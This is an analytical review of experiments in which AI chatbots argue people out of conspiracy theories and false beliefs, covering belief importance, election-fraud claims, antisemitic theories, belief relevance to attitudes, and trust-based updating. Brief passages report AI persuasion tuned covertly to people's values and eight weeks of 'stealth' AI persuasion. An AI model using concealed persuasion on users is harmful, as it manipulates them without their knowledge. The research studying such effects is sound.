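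This is surprising if the ratings are probabilities. The evidence that took someone from 80% to 50% in the earlier example divided their odds by four. The same evidence should take someone who is 99% sure only to 96%, because their odds fall from 99 to 1 to about 25 to 1. If the most certain people's ratings fall by as many points as everyone else's, they probably don't mean them as exact probabilities. An answer of 99 or 100 may just mean "I really believe this", and the person may have little more evidence than someone who answers 80.

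### Importance

Costello and colleagues wrote in 2024 that debunking dialogues worked even on people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Later analyses support this but also suggest that the dialogues work less well when the belief is important to the person.

In Study 2 of *Just the Facts*, 267 people rated the importance of their theory from 6 ("very important") to 8 ("extremely important"). Relative to control, the full dialogue reduced their belief by 9.8 points and everyone else's by 14.7 points. The effect did not vary significantly with importance (p = .112).

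The non-significant result doesn't show that importance is irrelevant, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Only 56 of the people with very important beliefs had a control conversation. Based on the intervals that Costello and colleagues report for the two groups, the true gap, estimated at 4.9 points, could be anywhere from 1 point in the opposite direction to 11 points. A study this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 8 points, which is more than half of the dialogue's whole effect.

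Other data make it likely that the gap is real. In the February–March 2024 experiment, which had more than twice as many people in the relevant groups, the effect was 3.1 points smaller for each standard deviation of importance (p = .001). The single message in Study 2 also worked less well for important beliefs (p = .004), and important beliefs fell less in Study 1, although that study had no control group. When the two randomised tests of the full dialogue are combined, the effect is 2.9 points smaller per standard deviation of importance, with an interval from 1.3 to 4.5.

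A result for gender in the same study shows the risk of relying on one p-value. The dialogue's effect was 17.3 points among women and 8.9 among men, and this was the only difference in Study 2 that remained significant after Costello and colleagues adjusted for the number of tests. But they found no such difference in Study 1 or in either of the 2024 experiments, so it was probably a fluke. By contrast, the result for importance was unconvincing in one test, but the same pattern appeared in all the others.

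The reason for the pattern is less clear, because nobody can randomly assign people to care about a theory. People who call a theory extremely important may know more of the arguments for it, or they may tend to choose theories that are harder to refute. For example, belief in secret elite control seems more likely to shape a whole worldview than belief in a moon hoax. Either way, the AI still needed evidence to change these beliefs. Among people who rated their theory very or extremely important, belief fell by only 1.6 points in the No Facts condition of Study 1 (33 people), compared with 8.0 points in the seven conditions with evidence.

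### Agreement among friends and family

Costello and colleagues also asked participants whether people close to them had ever said that they agreed with the theory, on a slider from "No, none of them" to "Yes, all of them". Among the quarter of participants who reported the most agreement, the full dialogue still reduced belief by 7.3 points relative to control, compared with about 13 points across all participants.

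As with importance, the test was significant for the single message (p = .011) but not for the full dialogue (p = .240). The two patterns didn't differ significantly from each other, however, and the estimates point in the same direction, so beliefs with a lot of social support probably change somewhat less in both formats. The results don't show that a conversation can overcome social support when a single message can't.

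These results may understate the importance of friends and family. Participants talk to the AI alone and give their second rating a few minutes later, before anyone they know can disagree with the AI. If social support mainly works by restoring a belief afterwards, researchers could detect this only by surveying participants again after they had talked to their friends, and Study 2 had no follow-up.

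### Republicans who believed the 2020 election was stolen

The link between a belief and political identity is harder to study than certainty or importance, because researchers can't tell from a person's party whether a particular theory is connected to it. In Study 2 of *Just the Facts*, the dialogue's effect was 4.5 points smaller among Republicans than among Democrats, but the interval ran from 10.2 points smaller to 1.2 points larger. Many of these people were discussing the moon landing or the Kennedy assassination, and neither topic is associated with either party.

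Claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election are much more closely tied to a party. *Dialogues on Democracy* reports two experiments, run before the 2024 election, with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed such claims. About 87% of them had voted for Donald Trump in 2020. Participants rated how likely it was that fraud had changed the outcome and also rated a summary of their own claim about the election.

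In the first experiment, some participants had an information-tailored dialogue, in which GPT-4 Turbo answered the reasons they had given for believing in fraud. Others had a values-tailored dialogue, in which the AI received both their reasons and a summary of values they had described earlier, and was told to fit its arguments to those values without making this obvious. This condition added values to the usual evidence-based approach. The comparison group got a simple statement from an AI that had been told to say the claim was false without using evidence or reasoning. The second experiment dropped the values-tailored dialogue and added a control conversation about cats and dogs.

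| Comparison | Fraud changed the outcome | The participant's own claim |
|---|---|---|
| Information-tailored dialogue against simple statement (first experiment) | −3.7 | −4.1 |
| Values-tailored dialogue against simple statement (first experiment) | −2.4 | −2.2 (not significant) |
| Information-tailored dialogue against pets (second experiment) | −3.6 | −4.4 |
| Simple statement against pets (second experiment) | −2.3 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |

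The values-tailored dialogue did no better than the information-tailored one, and may have done slightly worse. Its 2.4-point effect was no longer significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. Appealing to a Republican's values therefore seems to add little beyond answering their reasons, though the experiment didn't test an appeal to values alone.

People became less confident in their own claim when given evidence, but the simple statement had no effect. The result is less clear for the broader belief that fraud changed the outcome, where the information-tailored dialogue and the simple statement did not differ significantly in the second experiment. In the preregistered sample, the simple statement had the slightly larger effect (3.3 points against 2.8). Neither experiment detected an effect of the information-tailored dialogue on whether people expected a fair vote count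 in 2024.

These effects are much smaller than the 10.6-point fall for election fraud claims in the 2024 *Science* article. Political allegiance could explain some of the gap, because everyone here was a Republican and another election with the same candidate was approaching. The choice of topic could also matter, since people in the *Science* experiments could choose any conspiracy theory, while the researchers here asked everyone about the election. Another possible reason is that the sample came from the Lucid panel, whose members are less attentive, although a Lucid sample showed an 11-point effect in 2024.

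#### Did the strongest deniers change most?

The larger falls that *Dialogues on Democracy* reports among the strongest deniers could be regression to the mean. The paper's supplement shows that, in the group that talked about pets, each extra point of starting belief went with only 0.81 extra points afterwards. Someone who began 20 points above another person would therefore end only about 16 points above them, having fallen about 4 points more without hearing any counterevidence. That difference is as large as the whole effect of the information-tailored dialogue.

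The supplement to *Dialogues on Democracy* concludes that the dialogue's effect, relative to the comparison group, did not depend on how strongly people believed in fraud at first. The one significant test was in the first experiment, where the dialogue's effect on belief that fraud changed the outcome was 1.4 points smaller for every additional 10 points of starting belief (p = .030). When the researchers divided people into die-hards and others, the estimated effect of the information-tailored dialogue was larger for die-hards in three comparisons and smaller in the fourth, but chance could easily explain all four differences.

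The larger falls among the strongest deniers are therefore mostly regression to the mean. The dialogue seems to have worked about as well on them as on other participants, which agrees with the results on certainty in *Just the Facts*.

#### The Maryland experiment

Conway found no change in a similar group of 25 people who had supported Trump in 2020 and thought fraud had affected the result. Fifteen discussed the election with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and the other ten discussed music. Average confidence in the election group was 81.7 before the conversation and 81.9 afterwards. Conway suggests that brief factual rebuttals rarely dislodge beliefs that rest on distrust, moral conviction or partisan identity.

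The experiment had only 15 participants, so it was unlikely to show this. Individual changes had a standard deviation of 14.5 points, which means the true average could be anywhere from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 8. That range includes the effects of about 4 points reported in *Dialogues on Democracy*.

The chatbot may also have offered little rebuttal. Conway designed it to encourage reflection without directly challenging people. One participant complained that the "AI never gave me any facts to review and ponder", and another said it presented no evidence against their views. In this respect, the conversations resembled the largely ineffective No Facts condition. The thesis is weak evidence that partisan beliefs resist counterevidence, because at least some participants apparently received none.

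### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a good test of whether prejudice protects a belief from evidence, because they are centuries old and people who dislike Jews have a reason to welcome them. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, studied 1,224 American adults who rated at least one of six such theories above 50, one being that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published the study.

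The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents in January 2025. About half of those surveyed qualified. Those who qualified described their own version of the theory they had rated highest and their evidence for it, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first group had a debunking dialogue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The second talked with the same model about working from home. The third also talked with it about working from home, then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous.

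Belief fell by 13.1 points more after the debunking dialogue than after the unrelated conversation (95% interval 10.5 to 15.7), and by 9.3 points more than in the group that only read the warning. The warning alone therefore lowered belief by about 4 points more than the unrelated conversation did. Because the warning clearly hinted at what the researchers wanted to hear, a wish to please them probably doesn't explain most of the dialogue's effect, though some people may have reported less belief out of politeness after a long argument.

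The effect was about as large as those for ordinary conspiracy theories in 2024. This may be because people who share a prejudice still have their own reasons for believing a particular theory. One such theory is the "Great Replacement", the idea that Jewish groups are deliberately changing the population of the United States. Of the claims participants made to support it, 60% came from only one person each. A general leaflet could answer few of these claims, but an AI can respond to whichever one a person makes.

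The dialogue had less effect on people who viewed Jews most unfavourably at the start (p = .001). It probably also had less effect on the quarter who most strongly believed the six theories overall, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = .052). Political party did not clearly matter. Someone's certainty about one theory may therefore predict their resistance less well than their feelings about the people accused in it.

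#### After a month

Five to six weeks later, 896 of the participants answered a follow-up survey. In the debunking group, average belief had fallen from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 just after it. At follow-up it was 70.3, so 80% of the fall remained.

Rabb and colleagues also give a much lower figure, 49%. This is the slope relating each person's change at the follow-up to their immediate change, which would be 1 if everyone kept their new rating and 0 if everyone returned to their old one. They explain the gap between the two figures mostly by regression to the mean, because belief in the control group also fell over the month. But noise in the ratings just after the conversation can lower the slope even if nobody's real belief returns to its old level, so 49% may be too low. A direct comparison of the groups still found a significant effect on belief after a month.

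#### Feelings towards Jews

Participants also rated how favourably they viewed Jews on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, the dialogue had no detectable effect on this rating, but many participants already viewed Jews favourably even though they believed an antisemitic theory.

Among the 266 people whose initial favourability was below 50, favourability rose by 7.3 points more after the debunking dialogue than after the unrelated conversation (interval 3.5 to 11.2), and by 6.1 points more than in the group that read the warning. Regression to the mean can't explain these differences, because it would raise low ratings in every group. The researchers had also decided in advance to test whether the effect depended on people's initial view.

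Whether the improvement lasted is less certain. The slope method suggests that 53% of it remained at the follow-up, but a direct comparison of the groups found no significant difference. The group was small and some people didn't return, so that comparison could easily have missed a real effect of a few points.

### People who are too committed to take part

The experiments include many people who are certain of their theories, and hundreds who call them very important. It is harder to predict how someone who runs a conspiracy forum or has lost friends over a theory would respond to counterevidence. The importance scale ends at "extremely important", and both that person and someone who only reads about the subject casually could choose that answer.

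People signed up for *Just the Facts* without knowing that it concerned conspiracy theories, so its subject didn't keep them from joining. Relatively few left once they found out. Even so, Costello and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may not represent the most committed believers. People who distrust researchers may never join a survey panel.

Some people also leave before the AI can persuade them. In the antisemitism study, 241 participants dropped out before the conversations began and 64 dropped out after they began. Rabb and colleagues found no sign that the 64 differed from those who stayed, but they don't report the same check for the 241. In the second election experiment, about 14% left the information-tailored dialogue and 15% left the chat about pets, so counterevidence doesn't seem to have driven them away.

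A much larger share of people drop out when taking part is entirely voluntary. Dollman found that the public debunking website had over 30,000 visitors in its first few months, but the vast majority left without finishing a conversation. Many were probably just curious after reading about the site in the news, so this doesn't show how many committed believers refused to talk.

The transcripts of the 2024 experiments hint at what might happen if they did talk. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, report that resistance was central to the conversations of the people most invested in a theory. This fits the smaller effects for important beliefs but doesn't independently confirm them, because some of the evidence for those effects comes from the same experiments.

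Even if a dialogue worked on very committed people, it would have little effect on the group as a whole if few of them agreed to have one:

average effect of offering a dialogue = share who accept × average effect on those who accept.

If one in ten members of a conspiracy forum accepted a dialogue with the AI and their belief fell by 10 points, average belief in the forum would fall by only 1 point. Researchers could measure this average effect by offering the dialogue to a random half of the members and later surveying everyone, including those who refused. None of the experiments described here has done so.

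## When a corrected belief changes an attitude

People often accept a correction without changing the attitude that the false belief seemed to support. A voter may learn from a fact-check that a politician's crime figures are wrong and still support both the politician and the harsher sentences the politician was defending. *When Information Affects Attitudes* (Liu, Velez and Clifford, 2025) describes this as the usual result of fact-checking studies, in which corrections reliably change beliefs but have a negligible effect on attitudes.

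*Challenges to political beliefs might engage brain networks tied to self-reflection* (Dolan, 2026) describes a brain imaging study in Poland that found a similar contrast. After reading counterarguments, people with strong left-wing views became less confident in factual claims but barely changed their political beliefs. This evidence is indirect because the researchers challenged the factual claims and the political beliefs separately, so it doesn't show whether someone who gives up a fact also reconsiders an attitude that rests on it.

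Attitudes can change after a conversation with an AI. In a study by Rabb and colleagues, people who disliked Jews viewed them more favourably after debunking dialogues. Kalla (2026) found in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that one openly persuasive AI conversation shifted attitudes to an economic policy by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion did. Even so, correcting a fact often leaves the attitude unchanged.

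Liu and his coauthors think that whether a corrected belief changes an attitude depends on belief relevance, which is how much the belief bears on the person's attitude. Fact-checkers usually pick a claim because it is false and widely repeated. Many people who believe the claim may have formed their attitude for other reasons, so a correction can change their belief without changing their attitude much.

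### An attitude as a weighted sum

Psychologists have long described attitudes as sums of beliefs. The best-known version comes from Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, who in the 1970s treated a belief as the probability that something has a certain attribute, and multiplied it by how good or bad the person considers that attribute. In a simplified form,

A = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ,

where A is the attitude, each b is the strength of a belief, and each w is the weight of that belief in the attitude. The weight represents belief relevance. If the weights stay the same, a correction that changes only the first belief changes the attitude by

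change in A = w₁ × change in b₁.

In a made-up example, someone supports the death penalty and holds three beliefs about it. Their focal belief, the one they name as central to their attitude, is that it deters murder. Their distal belief, which bears on the same attitude but wasn't mentioned, is that it costs less than life imprisonment. They also believe that executions bring relief to victims' families. All ratings run from 0 to 100.

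| | Weight | Before | After a correction about deterrence | After a correction about cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It deters murder | 0.6 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| It costs less than life imprisonment | 0.1 | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| It brings relief to families | 0.3 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| **Support for the death penalty** | | **82** | **70** | **80** |

Both corrections lower a belief by 20 points, but support falls by 12 points in one case and by 2 in the other. A researcher who measured only beliefs would call the corrections equally successful.

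The belief that is easiest to correct may have less effect on an attitude than one that is harder to correct. In the United States, death penalty cases generally cost more than cases that end in life imprisonment, because the trials and appeals take so long. The evidence on deterrence is harder to interpret. An AI might therefore lower a person's belief that the death penalty saves money by 60 points and their belief that it deters crime by only 20, yet the smaller correction would reduce support by 12 points and the larger one by 6.

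The model can also explain why an ordinary fact-check seems not to change attitudes. Suppose that one supporter in five relies on deterrence as heavily as this person does, and that the other four give it a weight of 0.1. A fact-check that lowers everyone's belief in deterrence by 20 points would lower average support by 4 points. If support has a standard deviation of 25 points and researchers compare two groups only afterwards, they need about 610 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They would need only about 70 per group to detect the 12-point drop among the heavy reliers, but about 2,450 to detect the 2-point drop among the rest. Some of the "negligible" effects on attitudes may therefore be real effects that the studies were too small to detect.

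An attitude may rest only partly on factual beliefs. Someone who supports the death penalty because they think murderers deserve to die has a reason that no crime statistic can refute. In the formula, that reason would be a constant added to the sum, and the larger it is, the less any correction can achieve.

### Correcting focal and distal beliefs

To test whether relevance matters, researchers need to know which beliefs each person's attitude rests on, since these vary. Many experiments on AI persuasion aren't designed to identify them. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes several in which people reported their support for a policy or candidate after reading or discussing an AI's arguments. Such experiments can show that an attitude changed, but not which belief changed it.

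Liu, Velez and Clifford used a language model to ask participants about an issue on which they held a strong attitude and the beliefs central to it. The conversation followed a plan but adapted to their answers. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions. One group received an argument, written by a language model, against a focal belief, meaning a central belief they had described. A second group received one against a distal belief, which was relevant to the same attitude but which they had not mentioned. The control group received a placebo.

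While most debunking dialogues start from a belief, Liu and his coauthors started from an attitude and then looked for the factual beliefs behind it, so they could measure both in the same person.

They ran the experiment on two large online convenience samples, made up of people who were easy to recruit rather than drawn at random from the population. The arguments lowered belief in both the focal and the distal claims, and belief was still lower at the follow-up. Attitudes changed more, and the change lasted better, when the argument addressed the focal belief. The follow-up is given as one week in the June 2025 preprint, but as ten days in the version that Liu lists as forthcoming in the *American Political Science Review*, now called *Beyond Belief Change*.

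The correction also weakened focal beliefs, even though they support attitudes that people care about. The earlier experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that beliefs change somewhat less when people call them important to their view of the world, so a focal belief's role in the attitude may give it some protection, but not enough to stop the correction from working. Focal and distal beliefs didn't necessarily fall by the same amount, and the experiment didn't compare focal beliefs with beliefs unconnected to any strong attitude. A belief's relevance to the attitude had a clearer effect on how the attitude responded than on whether the correction weakened the belief.

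The greater durability is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the effect faded more slowly or only that it started larger and was easier to detect later. In the death penalty example, suppose that the corrected belief falls 20 points at first and is still 15 points below its starting level at the follow-up. The weighted sum predicts that support is then 9 points lower if the correction was about deterrence and 1.5 points lower if it was about cost. Both effects have kept three quarters of their original size, but a study could easily detect the 9 points and miss the 1.5.

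If attitudes kept a larger *share* of their change after a focal correction, the simple model would not fully explain it. People might remember an answer to their own main reason better than an answer to a point they never raised. They might also be reminded of that answer whenever they thought about the issue.

### Other explanations for the difference

An argument against a focal belief is more relevant than one against a distal belief, and it also answers something the person has just told the AI. They may therefore pay closer attention to it and find it more convincing. If the focal belief weakened more for that reason, the attitude would also change more, even if both beliefs had the same weight.

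Researchers can check this by dividing the change in attitude by the change in belief. Suppose a focal belief falls by 30 points and the attitude by 6, while a distal belief falls by 10 points and the attitude by 2. The attitude has changed three times as much in the focal condition, but the ratio is 0.2 in both, so relevance would explain none of the difference. If instead both beliefs fell by 20 points, and the attitude fell by 12 points in the focal condition and 2 in the distal condition, the ratios would be 0.6 and 0.1.

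These ratios equal the weights only if the argument affects the attitude solely through the belief it is meant to correct. A language model arguing against deterrence might add that courts sometimes execute innocent people, which could lower a reader's support for the death penalty even if the reader still thought executions deterred murder. The preprint describes the messages as factual arguments, and the later version calls them counterarguments, a broader term that could include such points. Asking people afterwards about several beliefs on the issue would show whether the argument had changed any besides the one it was meant to correct.

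Attitudes can also influence beliefs. Someone who has started to dislike a policy may become more willing to believe that it doesn't work. In that case, part of the fall in the focal belief would be a result of the change in attitude, not its cause.

People may also accept a correction without thinking about what follows from it. Beliefs and behaviour are often only weakly associated, and *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence Beliefs and Belief to Behavior Inferences* (2025) proposes that a belief affects behaviour only when the person reasons from one to the other. Something similar may be true of attitudes. Someone who learns that executions are expensive might never ask whether that is a reason to oppose them.

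People in the focal condition have just explained that they hold the attitude *because* of the belief, so when the belief weakens, the consequence for the attitude is obvious. People in the distal condition have not been asked to connect the two. The gap between the conditions could therefore come partly from what people were thinking about at the time.

Researchers could test this by asking a random half of each group, just after the correction, what it implies for their view of the policy. If the question made distal corrections nearly as effective as focal ones, the distal beliefs would have been relevant but people had not used them. If it made no difference, a low weight would be the better explanation. The distinction would matter in practice because it is much easier to point out a connection people have missed than to give them a new reason to care.

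### When the stated reason isn't the real one

The method depends on people knowing why they hold their attitudes, and they may not. Someone may have come to support the death penalty because their parents did, or out of anger at a particular crime, and found the argument about deterrence later. *Beyond Belief Change* (2026), Columbia University's announcement of a talk by Velez, describes focal beliefs as those that people "use to justify" their attitudes, but people can sincerely justify an attitude with a belief that didn't cause it.

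In the experiment, focal corrections changed attitudes more than corrections of claims the person never mentioned. This is evidence that not every stated reason is a rationalisation of this kind, because such a rationalisation would have zero weight, and refuting it would change attitudes no more than refuting an unmentioned claim.

Correcting a stated reason can change attitudes more on average than correcting a distal belief, even if many people's stated reasons are rationalisations. Suppose the stated reason has a weight of 0.6 for half the participants and zero for the other half. A 20-point fall in the belief then lowers the attitude by 6 points on average, three times the effect of the same fall in a distal belief with a weight of 0.1. We can't tell from the average which half a given person belongs to.

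The attitude might also change because people want to look consistent. Someone who tells an AI that they support a policy because it works, and then concedes that it doesn't, would look inconsistent if they left their support at 90, so they may lower it. Someone who concedes a distal point is under less pressure, since they never claimed that it mattered. As with politeness in the debunking dialogues, the lasting effect makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

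A better test would ask people for several reasons and how much each one matters to them, and then randomly choose which reason to refute. Every argument would then address a reason that the person had said mattered at least a little. If attitudes changed most when the AI refuted the reasons people had rated highest, the ratings would be informative about which reasons matter. If attitudes changed equally regardless of which reason was refuted, that would suggest that people can list their reasons but can't tell which of them matter.

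#### Finding another reason

Even a real reason can be replaced. In the example, support fell from 82 to 70 when the belief in deterrence fell from 80 to 60. The person might then decide that deterrence was never the main point, and that what really matters is relief for the victims' families. If the weights of these two beliefs swap places, support becomes

0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 70 + 0.6 × 90 = 79.

Support is now only 3 points below where it started, although the person fully accepts the correction and no belief has recovered. This can be reasonable, though it can look like stubbornness from outside. People rarely have to state all their reasons, and losing one may lead them to think properly about the others for the first time. It would be suspicious if a person always gave more weight to whichever reason had not been refuted.

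If people replace a lost reason with another, their belief should stay low while their attitude returns towards its earlier level. Researchers could detect this by asking people for their reasons again at the follow-up. Attitudes changed more durably after focal corrections, which suggests that most people did not fully make up for the lost reason within ten days. A longer period would give them more time to find a substitute or hear one from somebody else. Liu lists a study on the decay of belief and attitude change among his work in progress.

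The weighted sum may also be the wrong model for people who consider each of their reasons sufficient. Someone who thinks that deterrence alone would justify the death penalty, and that relief for families alone would too, need not change their mind until they have lost both reasons. An AI that refutes only one would appear to have failed, although it has removed one of the two. Experiments that correct only one belief per person can't distinguish a belief backed up by another sufficient reason from a belief with a low weight.

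### Finding the structure without asking for reasons

If people can't always identify their own reasons, researchers could try to infer the connections from what people believe. Survey researchers usually do this by asking many people about many subjects and calculating which answers go together. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, collected responses to a diverse set of attitude statements and found that GPT-4o could recreate the correlations between them. It could do this even for attitudes on dissimilar topics, so it was not relying only on similarities between statements.

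Other researchers have tried to recover the same kind of structure from ordinary writing. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post a belief and invite others to argue against it. In *Recovering belief structures using a language model on a naturalistic dataset*, Papakonstantinou, Zhiteneva and colleagues (2025) used a GPT-4-based system to infer the beliefs of 346 users from 3,082 of their posts. They chose the topics using survey answers from a separate group. The patterns in the posts agreed moderately well with those in structured surveys, and the users fell into clusters that matched familiar political divisions.

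The group's fuller paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Belief Inference* (2025), used a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned for this task and checked the model's results against surveys and human readers' judgements of the posts. It concludes that the model can recover belief structures effectively, which would let researchers study far more people and topics than individual interviews allow.

However, these maps are not a reliable guide to which correction will change an attitude. They show which views tend to occur in the same people, and this can happen even if neither view depends on the other. For example, supporters of the death penalty may be more likely than opponents to think that it saves money simply because both views are common in the same party. In that case, correcting the belief about cost would not change anyone's support, even if the correlation were strong.

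A weak correlation can also make an important belief look irrelevant. If nearly everyone in a survey believes that a policy will reduce crime, that belief varies too little to correlate much with anything, but it might still be the main reason many of them support the policy.

In experiments, researchers avoid this problem by changing the belief themselves, but they can estimate only its average weight across a group. Nobody can both receive and not receive the same correction, so even a perfect experiment can't measure how much a belief matters to one person. Researchers could combine belief maps with stated reasons here. When someone gives a reason that also predicts the attitude in other people, there are two independent grounds for thinking it matters.

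#### Beliefs that support other beliefs

A map of this kind could also show indirect connections, which the simple weighted sum leaves out. Suppose our supporter's belief in deterrence is based on a famous statistical study, and each 1-point fall in their trust in the study lowers that belief by half a point. Trust in the study has no direct weight in the attitude, but a 20-point fall in it would lower the belief in deterrence by 10 points, and so support by 6.

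That is three times the effect of a 20-point correction to the belief about cost. A belief that the person never mentioned can therefore matter more than one that obviously concerns the policy. "Distal" describes what people say, so a distal belief can still have a large influence. In the experiment by Liu and his coauthors, some distal beliefs may have affected attitudes through the focal ones, which would make the measured gap smaller than the gap between the direct weights.

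Psychologists have proposed that beliefs and attitudes connected to many others should be especially hard to change, since changing one would put pressure on all the others. Brandt and Vallabha (2023) tested this in *Inter‐attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes*, with one experiment on 890 American conservatives and two on 1,305 and 1,293 liberals. They mapped how people's political attitudes were connected, and measured attitudes before and after trying to change them with arguments that used moral reframing. Attitudes more central to the network did not appear to be more resistant.

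Centrality in this sense describes how an attitude is connected to other attitudes, while belief relevance describes how much a factual belief contributes to an attitude. The messages also appealed to values rather than presenting counterevidence. Still, the result is consistent with the fall in focal beliefs. In both cases, views that other views depended on were not clearly harder to change.

#### The same fact with opposite weights

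Maps that average over many people can also hide disagreement about what a fact implies. Two supporters of the death penalty might accept that it costs more than life imprisonment. One concludes that the state is wasting money and becomes less supportive. The other blames the cost on long appeals and concludes that the state should carry out executions sooner. Their attitudes have moved further apart even though both accepted the correction.

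In *Change My View*, Freeborn, Alikani and Sicilia (2026) give a formal account of how shared evidence can rationally drive people apart, even when they update their beliefs correctly and would normally be expected to agree in the end. This can happen when each person's beliefs are linked and people start from different background assumptions. The paper argues that effective persuasion then requires agreement on the assumptions that determine how evidence counts.

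In the example, the AI would have to discuss what the appeals are for and how many wrongful convictions they uncover before the second person might count the cost against the policy. Repeating the figures would not help, since that person already accepts them. In a conversation, an AI can learn about such assumptions by asking what a fact would mean to someone if it were true, while the writer of a fact-check has to guess.

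### Changing the attitude and leaving the false belief alone

In the weighted sum, an attitude can change because another belief has changed, even if the false belief stays as strong as before. The psychologists Christopher Calabrese and Dolores Albarracín use the term "bypassing" for persuasion that works this way. *Animal Advocates Don't Have To Debunk Every Lie*, from the animal advocacy newsletter HERBIVORE CLUB (2026), explains that the persuader draws attention to a different belief that leads to the opposite conclusion, without disputing the false claim. Calabrese and Albarracín found that bypassing sometimes changes attitudes as much as a correction does.

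In the example, an AI could leave the belief in deterrence at 80 and tell the person about prisoners who were sentenced to death and later found innocent. If the belief that the death penalty puts innocent people at risk has a weight of −0.4, a 30-point rise in that belief lowers support by 12 points. Correcting the belief in deterrence by 20 points would lower support by the same amount.

The consensus message in the climate experiment by Czarnek and colleagues may be an unplanned case of this, since it improved general attitudes without significantly weakening people's own reservations. It presumably strengthened some other belief, such as that climate change is serious.

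Attitudes are a poor measure of whether an AI has corrected a false belief. Someone who now opposes the death penalty because of wrongful convictions may still believe a false claim about deterrence, and may repeat it to others or rely on it when thinking about prison sentences. A person can also drop a false belief completely and still have good reasons to keep the same attitude. A study therefore has to measure the belief and the attitude separately, as Liu and his coauthors did, to tell a correction that failed from one that succeeded but had little relevance to the attitude.

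## Motivated reasoning and reasonable distrust

Someone who keeps a belief after an AI has presented good counterevidence may want the belief to be true. Psychologists call judging evidence by whether one welcomes its conclusion motivated reasoning. But the person may also doubt that the AI is reliable, and evidence from an unreliable source is a poor reason to change one's mind. In both cases the person's rating of the belief stays high, but only motivated reasoning is clearly a mistake.

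### Three theories of motivated reasoning

The psychologist Ziva Kunda proposed in 1990 that people approach new information with one of two goals. *Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024) describes these as reaching an accurate conclusion and minimising friction with their existing beliefs. Kunda called the wish to reach a particular conclusion a directional goal. People with such a goal look harder for faults in unwelcome evidence, but they still need a justification that seems reasonable. The theory therefore predicts the most resistance when the evidence is ambiguous, because such evidence is easy to explain away.

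The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave emotion a larger role in 2006. They argued that people store feelings in memory along with political concepts such as gun control, and that these feelings return as soon as the concept comes up again. The feelings create the directional goal before the person has thought about the argument. They predicted that people would rate welcome arguments as stronger and put more effort into attacking unwelcome ones. A person who thinks of enough objections may end up with more reasons for their view than they started with, and so hold it more strongly. Taber and Lodge expected this mainly from people with strong attitudes who face heated arguments.

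The legal scholar Dan Kahan theorizes that people engage in motivated reasoning to protect their place in a group. *Identity-protective reasoning* (Flores, 2025) defines this as motivated reasoning driven by defending a social identity. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but that person can lose friends by holding an opinion their group rejects. The theory predicts that people will resist counterevidence to a belief that marks membership of their group, but will accept a correction about how much of the brain we use. Kahan also expects people who reason well to be good at defending their group's beliefs, since they can find better objections to the counterevidence.

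The evidence on how reasoning ability affects motivated reasoning is mixed. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026) reports that people with higher cognitive ability judged political news more accurately overall, even when the correct answer contradicted their own position. On some topics, however, they showed more motivated reasoning. People also showed more of it on complex topics than on simple ones, which fits Kunda's idea that people reach the conclusion they want only when they can construct a justification for it.

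### Updating with doubt about the source

The rival account assumes that people update their beliefs by the rules of probability (Bayesian updating) but are unsure whether the AI is reliable. It does not require them to want a particular conclusion.

Suppose someone is 80% confident in a theory. A reliable AI would report a certain piece of counterevidence with probability 0.8 if the theory is false, and with probability only 0.1 if it is true. An unreliable AI would report it with probability 0.8 either way, perhaps because its maker told it to argue against every conspiracy theory. If trust is the probability that the AI is reliable, then

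P(report, if the theory is true) = trust × 0.1 + (1 − trust) × 0.8.

If the theory is false, the probability is 0.8 whatever the trust. With trust of 0.9, the report has a probability of 0.17 if the theory is true, so the likelihood ratio is 0.17/0.8. Odds of 4 to 1 become 0.85 to 1, and belief falls from 80% to 46%. The same calculation gives a much smaller fall when trust is low:

| Trust before | Belief before | Belief after | Trust after |
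|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 46% | 73% |
| 60% | 80% | 66% | 31% |
| 30% | 80% | 75% | 11% |

None of the people in the table are biased. The person with 30% trust barely changes their mind because they think the AI would probably have produced the same counterevidence even if the theory were true.

The last column shows that trust falls too. Someone who thinks a theory is probably true will see an AI that argues against it as less reliable, just as they would think a thermometer was broken if it showed 30°C in a snowstorm. They then become less likely to believe the AI's next statement on any subject.

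Presenting more evidence doesn't solve the problem if all of it comes from the same AI. Suppose the AI reports many such pieces of counterevidence, each as likely as the first. If the AI is reliable, the theory is now almost certainly false. But an unreliable AI would have reported them all anyway, so the likelihood ratio can't fall below 1 minus trust. This keeps belief from falling below 74% for the person with 30% trust and 29% for the person with 90% trust.

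The limit disappears if people can judge the evidence themselves. Someone who doubts everything an AI reports can still see that a plot with thousands of members would be hard to keep secret, and can look up a court record the AI mentions. The model therefore overestimates the role of trust when the AI presents arguments as well as facts, as it did in the debunking dialogues.

Even an argument that seems convincing may be a weak reason to change one's mind. A believer who has watched many hours of videos about a theory knows they remember only a small part of the case for it. If they can't answer the AI, they may reasonably think someone they trust could. Most people would react the same way to a stranger who presented a clever argument against evolution.

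### Beliefs that protect themselves

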